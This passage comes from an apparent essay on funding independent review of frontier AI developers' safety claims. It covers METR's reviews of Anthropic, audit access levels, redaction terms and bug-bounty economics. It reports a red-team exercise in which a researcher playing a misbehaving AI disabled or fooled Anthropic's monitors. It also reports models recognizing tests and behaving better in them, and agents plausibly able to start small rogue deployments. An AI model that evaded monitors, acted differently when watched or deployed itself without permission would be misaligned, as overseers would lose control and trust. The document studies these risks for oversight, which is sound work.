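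The team also wrote three counter-cases. The first is that a model's behavior on particular tests cannot show that it lacks a dangerous ability. The second is an objection to comparing AI systems with employees, since an AI can produce more work, and faster, than people can check. The third is that testing the product is never enough without also examining the organization that builds and runs it.

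METR found an equally basic defeater in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Claude could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction.

### Checking the evidence

The useful question about a piece of evidence is how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Let C be the claim that the monitor catches at least 95 percent of the harmful flaws the model would write, and E the result that it caught at least 190 of 200 planted ones. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

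P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false)

Suppose the monitor would do this well 90 percent of the time if the claim were true. If the planted flaws were unusually easy to spot, it might also do this well 60 percent of the time if the claim were false. The ratio is then 1.5, and someone who gave the claim a 50 percent chance beforehand should raise that to 60 percent. If staff had instead based the planted flaws closely on the model's own mistakes, the monitor might do this well only 10 percent of the time if the claim were false. The ratio would then be 9, and the same person should move from 50 to 90 percent.

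Barrett and colleagues asked this question about DeepMind's tests but answered in words, because any numbers would have been highly subjective. They judged that the stealth tests moderately confirmed that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly confirmed that it would lack such stealth in actual use. The two people who did this work found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful", so a funder should probably treat it as optional.

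METR's strongest objections to Anthropic's evidence concerned a survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it, and reported that none thought so. In March METR observed that five had initially answered differently. Three had thought it likely, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic had then contacted those five, which might have pressured them to change their minds, and METR wrote at the time that all five did.

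That turned out to be wrong. For the May review, Anthropic supplied the survey questions and more detail about the follow-up, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR explained that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. More seriously, the most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 16 employees could have put the chance at 40 percent and Anthropic would still have reported that none of them expected it. METR had already reviewed this survey once without finding either problem. A brief should therefore entitle the reviewer to see the questions and the individual answers, not just the developer's summary.

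The other main objection in March was that Claude might recognize Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them than elsewhere. METR also knew of several minor kinds of misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there were more. It recommended that Anthropic measure how often the model recognizes a test and how this affects its behavior.

### Judging what the developer withholds

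For the March review, Anthropic gave METR its full sabotage report, including five passages it planned to redact. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were correct, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any deleted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions largely reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

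Developers can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. In May, METR had no redactions to judge, but Anthropic's argument relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published this material, so a funder who wants the reviewer to judge such omissions has to ask for that.

The public and private versions of a report may also differ in how confident they sound. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement matched the central estimate but would have left readers more certain than Anthropic was. The reviewer should compare the developer's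 confidence in each version, as well as check what is missing.

### The verdict and the developer's response

In May, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low, but agreed with the conclusion anyway. It relied instead on its own tests of Claude and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed.

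METR considered the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its main conclusion because other evidence had persuaded it. Both judgments are reasonable, but METR's rating scale obscures the first. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion, so it rated no issue as critical. Someone who glanced at the ratings would see "agree" and could easily miss that METR found the evidence inadequate. The invented brief therefore asks for two separate verdicts.

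A funder who wants to know whether a developer made a sound decision should tell the reviewer to set aside what people learned afterward. In March, for example, METR was more confident because Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence about whether the model was dangerous, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model.

METR concluded in March that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Two careful readers could take that to mean quite different probabilities. A numerical range would be clearer, though only tests of reviewers' accuracy can show whether their ranges deserve trust. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking the developer which parts of its case it considers weakest, but only after the reviewers have formed their own view.

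Anthropic responded to both of METR's reviews. In March it answered more than two dozen questions and revised its report, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR kept its objections about the survey and about Claude recognizing tests. In May, METR withdrew one significant and one minor objection because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and to specify that the software improvements in the question were "modest". These corrections made the report more accurate but added no evidence about what Claude could do. METR published reviews of both the original and the revised reports, and recommends reading the reviews of the originals, so readers can still see which mistakes Anthropic corrected.

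### What each team could and could not check

METR corresponded at length with Anthropic. Barrett's team worked from published documents, except that it received one clarification of the main claim before the project began and invited DeepMind to comment on a draft near the end. As a result, the two teams found different kinds of problems. Barrett's team mostly found undefined terms, unsupported premises and missing analysis, which a careful outsider can see. It could not tell whether DeepMind had done the missing analysis and kept it private.

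METR could ask Anthropic questions, and the answers sometimes eased one concern while raising another. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment testing whether Claude could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

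METR still depended on what Anthropic chose to tell it. In May it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with employees. It also lacked the expertise to investigate Anthropic's assumption about biology and cybersecurity in any depth, and it did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in how evaluations go wrong among the things an evaluator needs. That is sensible, but a reviewer with that expertise may know little about pathogens, so a brief that covers several dangers may need several reviewers.

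### Reviewing an argument or assessing the risk

In all three reviews, the developer chose the claim and most of the evidence. A reviewer may confirm that such an argument is sound and never consider a danger the developer did not mention. Barrett and colleagues partly avoided this problem by working out for themselves how Gemini could cause severe harm. They concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause such harm without any scheming, a possibility that DeepMind's argument did not address.

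In an independent assessment, the outsider chooses the question and gathers the evidence. METR did both a review and an independent assessment at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is also an independent assessment, but covers several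 developers.

An assessment can reveal dangers that a developer has overlooked, but it doesn't necessarily settle whether the developer's own reasoning was sound. Whether to fund an assessment or a review of that reasoning depends partly on how clear the developer has been. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. If this is true of a particular developer, a reviewer would have little to check, and the funder should pay for an assessment instead. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* offers some starting questions, including whether a company's internal AI agents could do serious harm undetected.

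### Staff time and cost

| Work | Calendar time | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's March review | 3 weeks | Not stated |
| METR's May review | 7 weeks | Not stated |
| Barrett and colleagues' review | 3 months | About 4 person-months |
| METR's autumn work at Anthropic | 11 weeks | About 6 person-months |

The times for METR's March and May reviews run from the day Anthropic shared its material to the day METR submitted its finished review for Anthropic's approval. The six members of Barrett's team each worked about one day a week. The last figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people and mentions about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

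None of this work has a market price. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and reviews, although developers give it free use of their models. At an assumed cost of $30,000 per person-month, including overheads, the DeepMind review would cost about $120,000 and METR's autumn work about $190,000. The developer's employees also spend time answering questions. Barrett's four person-months covered one round of criticism but no review of a corrected safety case.

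A funder can avoid some of this expense by paying in stages. Barrett and colleagues found serious gaps very early, but because they had little contact with DeepMind, they spent time reconstructing the missing hazard analysis and system description. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case at that point and asked for the missing documents. A contract could therefore first fund a week or two of work on the claim, the decision and a list of missing material, then release the rest of the money once the developer has supplied what the reviewer needs.

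## Getting access and keeping the right to publish

Withholding payment until the reviewer has the necessary documents puts little pressure on the developer, because the developer was never going to receive the money. Suppose a funder offers $1 million to test whether the 200 planted flaws in the invented example resemble the ones the model would write. The reviewer needs the planted flaws, a sample of the model's real mistakes and a working copy of the monitor, and the developer owns all three. The developer can refuse to share them or insist on approving the final report, and a bigger budget may not change either decision. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts can give the developer considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

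### What each level of access can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends more time and takes less on trust. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What a reviewer could conclude | What could still escape notice | Cost |
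|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Standard tests of this system turned up no glaring problem | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's internals, full safety cases, logs, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; lasting concealment | $1 million or more |
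| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine anything | No major training run or deployment is missing from the records | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | The company is keeping its commitments, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

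At level 1, a reviewer of the invented developer could write some new flaws and see whether the monitor caught them, but would have to take the company's word that the monitor reads every change. At level 2, the reviewer could rerun the original test, confirm that the monitor in use is the one the company tested, and ask engineers whether they inspect what it flags. The reviewer would probably need level 3 to discover that a research team was using a different model with no monitor. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit is right about the product it examined but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

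In January 2026 they thought that auditors could already work at level 1 and could reach level 2 by the middle of the year, but that level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 looked infeasible. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Moving from level 1 to level 2 takes the developer's permission as well as money, because a funder can pay for a longer engagement but only the developer can open its logs or let its staff talk to auditors.

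### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained unusually deep access for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also provided private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

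METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust. METR could not have answered this question by testing only the products on sale, because the question concerns the companies' best internal models and the safeguards around them.

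One part of the evidence came from a separate project started by an Anthropic employee. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's reasoning. METR therefore thought current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. A reviewer with only Anthropic's documents could hardly have established either point.

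METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies had to approve certain evaluation reports.

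METR had also made concessions, which it set out in a footnote. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its private information, so nobody can tell from a list of four participants whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies could also redact or anonymize information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice to readers.

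METR also admitted that it sometimes dropped unflattering points that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. Any careful author would cut such points, but METR's need for good relations with the companies may have affected how much proof it demanded before calling a claim defensible. METR acknowledged that this need affected which redactions it challenged. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although customers choosing between models and regulators deciding which company to inspect first would want them. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers know about these compromises only because METR disclosed them.

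### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators permanent access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish without the company's editorial control. The proposal was part of a plan to slow AI development, which required outside checks because companies could not otherwise trust each other's promises to slow down. Amodei conceded that Anthropic's own publications could not provide that check. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlighted the admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

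In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objected that evaluators who have a desk and a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges adds that some METR staff already had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR had disclosed, and that METR shares a research center with some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have the authority of the state, and a bank cannot cancel the arrangement when it dislikes the results.

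Keeping evaluators out of the building would not solve the problem, because they need to talk to staff. Chiodo also argues that auditors primarily need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. The conversations that explain the documents are often the same ones that make an evaluator sympathetic to the company. A funder could instead pay for a second team that never works at the company and challenges the first team's draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. These measures would probably reduce social capture, but they will not eliminate it in a small field where most people know each other.

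The other objection was that Anthropic reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Chiodo thought that a company that starts by reserving such a right has already failed on safety. Amodei answered that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Edwards remained wary and predicted that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

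The arrangement was soon tested. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

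Both sides can cite this result. The conclusion was awkward for Anthropic, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) set it beside Amodei's own appeals to slow down. Anthropic kept Amodei's promise not to stop METR from publishing it. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because another expert might have read the evidence differently. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on judgments that outsiders can't inspect.

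The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a developer interferes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written in October under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything or veto the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. Better access will tend to produce more redactions, even under better terms.

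### Terms to settle before the work starts

Six days after Amodei's proposal, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and several people who work for evaluators and so would benefit from the terms. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
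2. Each developer takes in several organizations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board.
4. The developer does not retaliate, and evaluators can count on their funding after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, apart from the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

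The letter points to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations, as one way to turn such conditions into working rules. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard to tests of biological risk. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, so it can see what the model could do if someone got past them. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. Developers can read a draft and point out confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavorable results. If SecureBio considers its access insufficient, it says so in the published report.

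A funder can make its grant conditional on terms like these, which also strengthens the reviewer's position in negotiations. A reviewer that depends on a developer's goodwill may be reluctant to insist on the right to publish, but it can truthfully tell the developer that it will lose the grant if it gives up that right.

The scope should name the systems and the parts of the company that the reviewer may examine. For the invented developer, a scope of "the coding model and its monitor" would leave out any model that only the research team uses. The contract should also let the reviewer widen the scope if they find something unexpected. The review period should start when the reviewer's access works, not when the parties sign, because a three-week review can easily lose a week to missing passwords. Developers should also have a deadline for answering questions.

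The Forum asks for candid one-on-one interviews. The reviewer should choose whom to interview, including people who operate the safeguards and people who wrote the safety argument, and no manager should sit in. An engineer who knows that people approve the monitor's warnings without reading them is unlikely to say so in front of their department head.

Redaction needs a procedure as well as a list of permitted grounds. The Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, and only within a limited time. Intellectual property is so broad a category that it would probably cover Anthropic's reason for its November redactions. The developer should therefore have to give a ground for each redaction, and somebody acceptable to both sides should settle disputes. METR's November assessment is a useful model because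 it includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, should receive the unredacted version.

Editorial control means that the developer may correct factual errors but the reviewer decides the conclusions. Readers also need to know the terms the two agreed on. The October review of Anthropic's risk report included a statement that the company could have vetoed the review, which helps readers decide how much weight to give it.

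None of the Forum's five conditions covers what happens if a developer ends the engagement early. The simplest remedy is to announce each review when it begins. In the earlier invented example, one argument in five has a serious flaw and a reviewer finds half of those flaws. Suppose the developer withdraws whenever the reviewer finds one, and 5 percent of all other reviews end early for unrelated reasons. Out of 1,000 reviews, 100 find a flaw and are never published, and 45 of the other 900 are never published either. Five of those 45 concern arguments with serious flaws that the reviewer missed, so 105 of the 145 unpublished reviews, or 72 percent, involve a serious flaw. Someone who knew that a review had started and never appeared should therefore raise the estimated chance of a flaw from 20 to 72 percent, while someone who had never heard of the review would stay at 20 percent.

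Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for refusals during an audit: if a company withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. A contract could cover redaction, disclosure and withdrawal in a few sentences:

> The developer has 14 days to mark passages for removal and must give a permitted ground for each. The reviewer may always publish its conclusions, the terms of access, a general description of what the developer removed, and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material. If either side ends the work early, the reviewer may announce this and publish any findings that reveal no confidential information.

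Some developers will reject these terms. METR presumably offered the silent exit because it thought companies would be more willing to join a pilot they could leave without embarrassment, and stricter terms might have attracted fewer than the four that joined. A funder who has to compromise should accept heavy redaction before it agrees to keep an abandoned review secret, because readers can discount a conclusion only if they know that evidence was removed or a review was abandoned.

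### Protection from retaliation

A developer can retaliate against a critic by closing their account, refusing them access next time or suing. The legal safe harbor proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) would reduce some of these risks. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow published disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a researcher trying to make a model misbehave can look just like a criminal doing the same, and an automatic ban may end the project long before any lawyer gets involved.

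*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes to how flaws in AI systems are reported. Researchers would file standard flaw reports and follow rules of conduct. Each developer would run a disclosure program that accepts many kinds of flaw and includes a safe harbor. A shared system would pass reports to everyone affected. This system is useful because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the rest exposed.

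Protection that is too broad could excuse people who steal data or publish instructions for an attack and call it research. Brundage and colleagues therefore favor safe harbors that apply only to auditors and researchers who follow established good practice. Even a generous safe harbor doesn't provide access to confidential evidence, and a developer can still decline to work with a critic again. Multi-year funding helps because an evaluator that can pay its staff for three years can more easily keep operating after losing one developer's cooperation.

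These protections are for outsiders, but reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found that the three broke rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, but that OpenAI objected to how Korbak did it. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

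These accounts do not settle whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI punished them for candor. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A contract can reduce the uncertainty by stating which subjects staff may discuss with the reviewer, which channels they should use, and that the developer will not discipline anyone for answering within those limits. The developer should send employees the same statement before the first interview. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, which would help with matters outside the agreed subjects.

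### Scrutiny that needs no permission

During these negotiations, a funder can pay for much work that requires no private access. Reviewers could examine any published safety argument almost entirely from public documents, as Barrett and colleagues did with DeepMind's.

Researchers can also test models that are already public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports. METR produced three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Models with downloadable weights are especially convenient because critics can run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot cut off access. However, a company's most capable internal model may behave differently from any model the public can use.

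Research on methods may be the best use of the money, since private buyers have little reason to fund it. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work at an AI lab. This matters for whether developers can trust their own tests, and anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a version of the experiment. A funder could likewise test the invented developer's central assumption without the developer's help, by collecting harmful flaws that public models have written and measuring whether a monitor catches them as often as it catches flaws planted by people.

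## Paying bounties for each flaw found

A funder who doesn't know who could find a flaw can promise a reward to anyone who finds one. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) reports that Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, started the first program called a bug bounty in 1995 with a budget of $50,000. Later programs have left good records of how outside checkers respond to money, but nearly all of those records concern software bugs, which are much easier to verify than mistakes in a safety argument.

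### The steps of a bounty

1. Set the scope. List the systems people may test and the findings that earn nothing, and promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules.
2. Define severity tiers, with examples. Wachs notes that judging severity remains subjective even so.
3. Publish a reward table. In May 2024, Google's ran from $100 for some flaws in low-priority applications to $31,337 for taking control of a server.
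4. Say what proof a report needs, which is usually a demonstration that the company can repeat.
5. Triage the reports. Staff discard the invalid ones, reproduce the rest and pass them to engineers.
6. Deal with duplicates. Companies rarely pay for a flaw that someone else has already reported, so a researcher can do weeks of sound work and earn nothing.
7. Pay, adjusting the amount for how serious the flaw proves to be and how well the researcher documented it.
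8. Decide what to disclose. Researchers want to publish because a public record helps their careers, while companies often prefer silence. Netscape paid only for flaws that stayed secret.

Many companies hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to handle much of this.

### Whether higher rewards bring more flaws

The most detailed evidence comes from Google, which raised its top rewards in July 2024. The maximum for its most sensitive domains (Tier 0) went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after. It counted only confirmed vulnerabilities and removed duplicates, which left 957 bugs from 487 researchers. For comparison, it used 367 bugs from two other Google programs whose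 reward tables had not changed.

After the increase, Google received roughly 50 bugs a month instead of 37. The comparison programs went from 14.9 to 16.5, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also estimated elasticities, the percentage change in what people supply for a one percent change in pay.

| Bugs counted | Increase per month | Elasticity | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
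| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 domains | 2.9 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The large Tier 0 figure rests on few bugs, about six in 18 months compared with about 20 in six months, and its interval is very wide. The elasticities also depend on the average payment per bug, which changes with the mix of bugs as well as with the posted rewards. In the comparison programs, the average payment rose by 76 percent even though Google had not changed the posted rewards.

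Timing also makes the effect of the higher rewards harder to isolate, because Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, with some publicity. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports remained. A large grant that drew top researchers away in December may have contributed to this result. The safest conclusion is that higher rewards moved skilled people toward the most valuable targets. It is much less clear whether they increased the total amount of bug-hunting.

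The split between veterans and newcomers fits this reading. Veterans found fewer bugs overall after the increase, as long-time participants tend to, but they found more in Tier 0 and wrote more exceptional reports. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive, perhaps because they were more skilled, worked harder or had come from other companies' programs. If they came from other programs, those programs lost part of what Google gained. Such a shift would matter a great deal to a funder of AI safety reviews, because only a few hundred people do that work full time.

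Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found similarly weak responses in more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs from 2014 to 2020, with an estimated median elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. Their estimate is probably too low because they could not account for the severity of bugs. HackerOne, where Ng worked, also told them that beginners care least about the size of the reward and the best researchers care most.

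An elasticity of 0.2 makes extra flaws expensive. If it holds at every level of pay, tripling the reward multiplies the number of flaws found by 3^0.2, or about 1.25. A program that paid for 100 flaws at $1,000 each would then pay for about 125 at $3,000 each. Its bill would rise from $100,000 to about $375,000, or about $11,000 for each extra flaw. Wang and colleagues define elasticity more simply, as the total percentage change in bugs divided by the total percentage change in pay. By that definition, tripling the reward brings 40 percent more flaws, and each extra one still costs $8,000. A funder should therefore raise rewards only for the flaws it most wants, as Google did.

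### What a confirmed flaw costs

Bounties look cheap if one counts only the rewards. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* uses data on 212 HackerOne programs, collected in the winter of 2018–19. The average program paid about $84,000 a year for 156 valid reports, or roughly $540 each. Payments averaged $225 for a minor flaw and $7,924 for a critical one, and a program could expect reports of about 13 critical flaws a year. Programs that paid more on average did not receive noticeably more reports.

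Sridhar and Ng point out that figures like these leave out platform fees and the cost of reading bad reports. That cost can exceed the rewards. Only 4 to 5 percent of the bugs reported to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment, according to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins*. At that rate, a program would have to read about 3,500 reports to find 156 valid ones. If each took half an hour to assess and staff time cost $100 an hour, triage would cost about $175,000, or twice the rewards. Sridhar and Ng report that invitation-only programs receive about a tenth as many invalid reports as public ones.

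Few people can make a living from bounties. In the data that Trail of Bits discusses, the seven most successful participants in Facebook's program averaged $34,255 a year. Across Facebook and HackerOne, 7 percent of participants collected 39 percent of the bounties. Trail of Bits concludes that a company might as well hire the best people as consultants. It sells that kind of consulting, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, with bounties this concentrated, a funder who expects a crowd may get a handful of experts and many messages to sort through.

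Programs also yield less as they age. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a program at the 75th percentile of age receives 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, which is a large drop when the median program receives four.

### What AI-generated reports have done

Bounties depend on reports being harder to write than to check, or at least not much easier. AI has made them much easier to write than to check. The best-known case is curl, a free tool that a huge number of programs use to transfer data. During 2025, its volunteers received more and more reports that sounded expert but were wrong. Stenberg, who leads the project, asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Fewer than 5 percent of reports turned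 out to be real vulnerabilities, and curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

By April, curl was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025, and nearly all of them involved AI. But 15 to 16 percent now described real vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post from the project. It is hard to tell whether ending the payments reduced the share of junk reports, because much better AI tools arrived in February, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects confirmed the same trend.

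*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence in favor of AI tools. Its data include 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between the start of 2024 and September 2026, most of them ordinary reports rather than bounty claims. The share that involved AI rose from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers either confirmed or rejected, the share confirmed rose by about five percentage points a quarter. Reports were more likely to be valid if the reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug, but not if the reporter had used it to write the report. Maintainers still rejected 23.5 percent of AI-generated demonstrations, compared with 5.1 percent of others.

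Better reports can be as much of a burden as bad ones, because someone has to check them and fix the flaws they describe. HackerOne received 130 percent more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Lee, 2026, *Navigating the AI Wave*). Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). The Internet Bug Bounty, which a group of software companies funds, paused new submissions in the spring. It had spent 80 percent of its money on finding flaws and 20 percent on fixing them, but AI had made finding them the easier task (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). On October 1, Google suspended most of its open-source bounty until 2027 because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated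 submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Wang and colleagues had used Google's program as one of their two comparisons, so their estimates describe a market that has since changed a lot.

Companies that kept their bounties have mostly made it harder to submit a report. GitHub's *Raising the bar* announced that researchers must provide a working demonstration of real harm, and that minor findings will earn merchandise instead of cash. HackerOne now verifies the identity of everyone who submits to a bounty. Its AI agents handle close to half of all reports, mainly by closing obvious duplicates and spam, and a person reviews the decision if the researcher objects. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn a reward. Cantina, another platform, requires a deposit,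 which it keeps if the report is spam and returns if the researcher made an honest mistake.

Such rules also put off good researchers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models a company whose bugs both honest researchers and criminals are trying to find. Stricter rules burden only the researchers, because criminals don't file reports. In the model's main example, a large increase in this burden cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. This would raise the company's losses by about 9 percent if reading reports cost nothing. The increase shrinks as reports become more expensive to read, and beyond some point the stricter rules save money. These numbers come from assumed values, but the problem also occurs in practice. The paper describes how GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys and got nothing, because the people checking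 its reports wanted proof that would have required an actual break-in.

### The bounties AI developers offer

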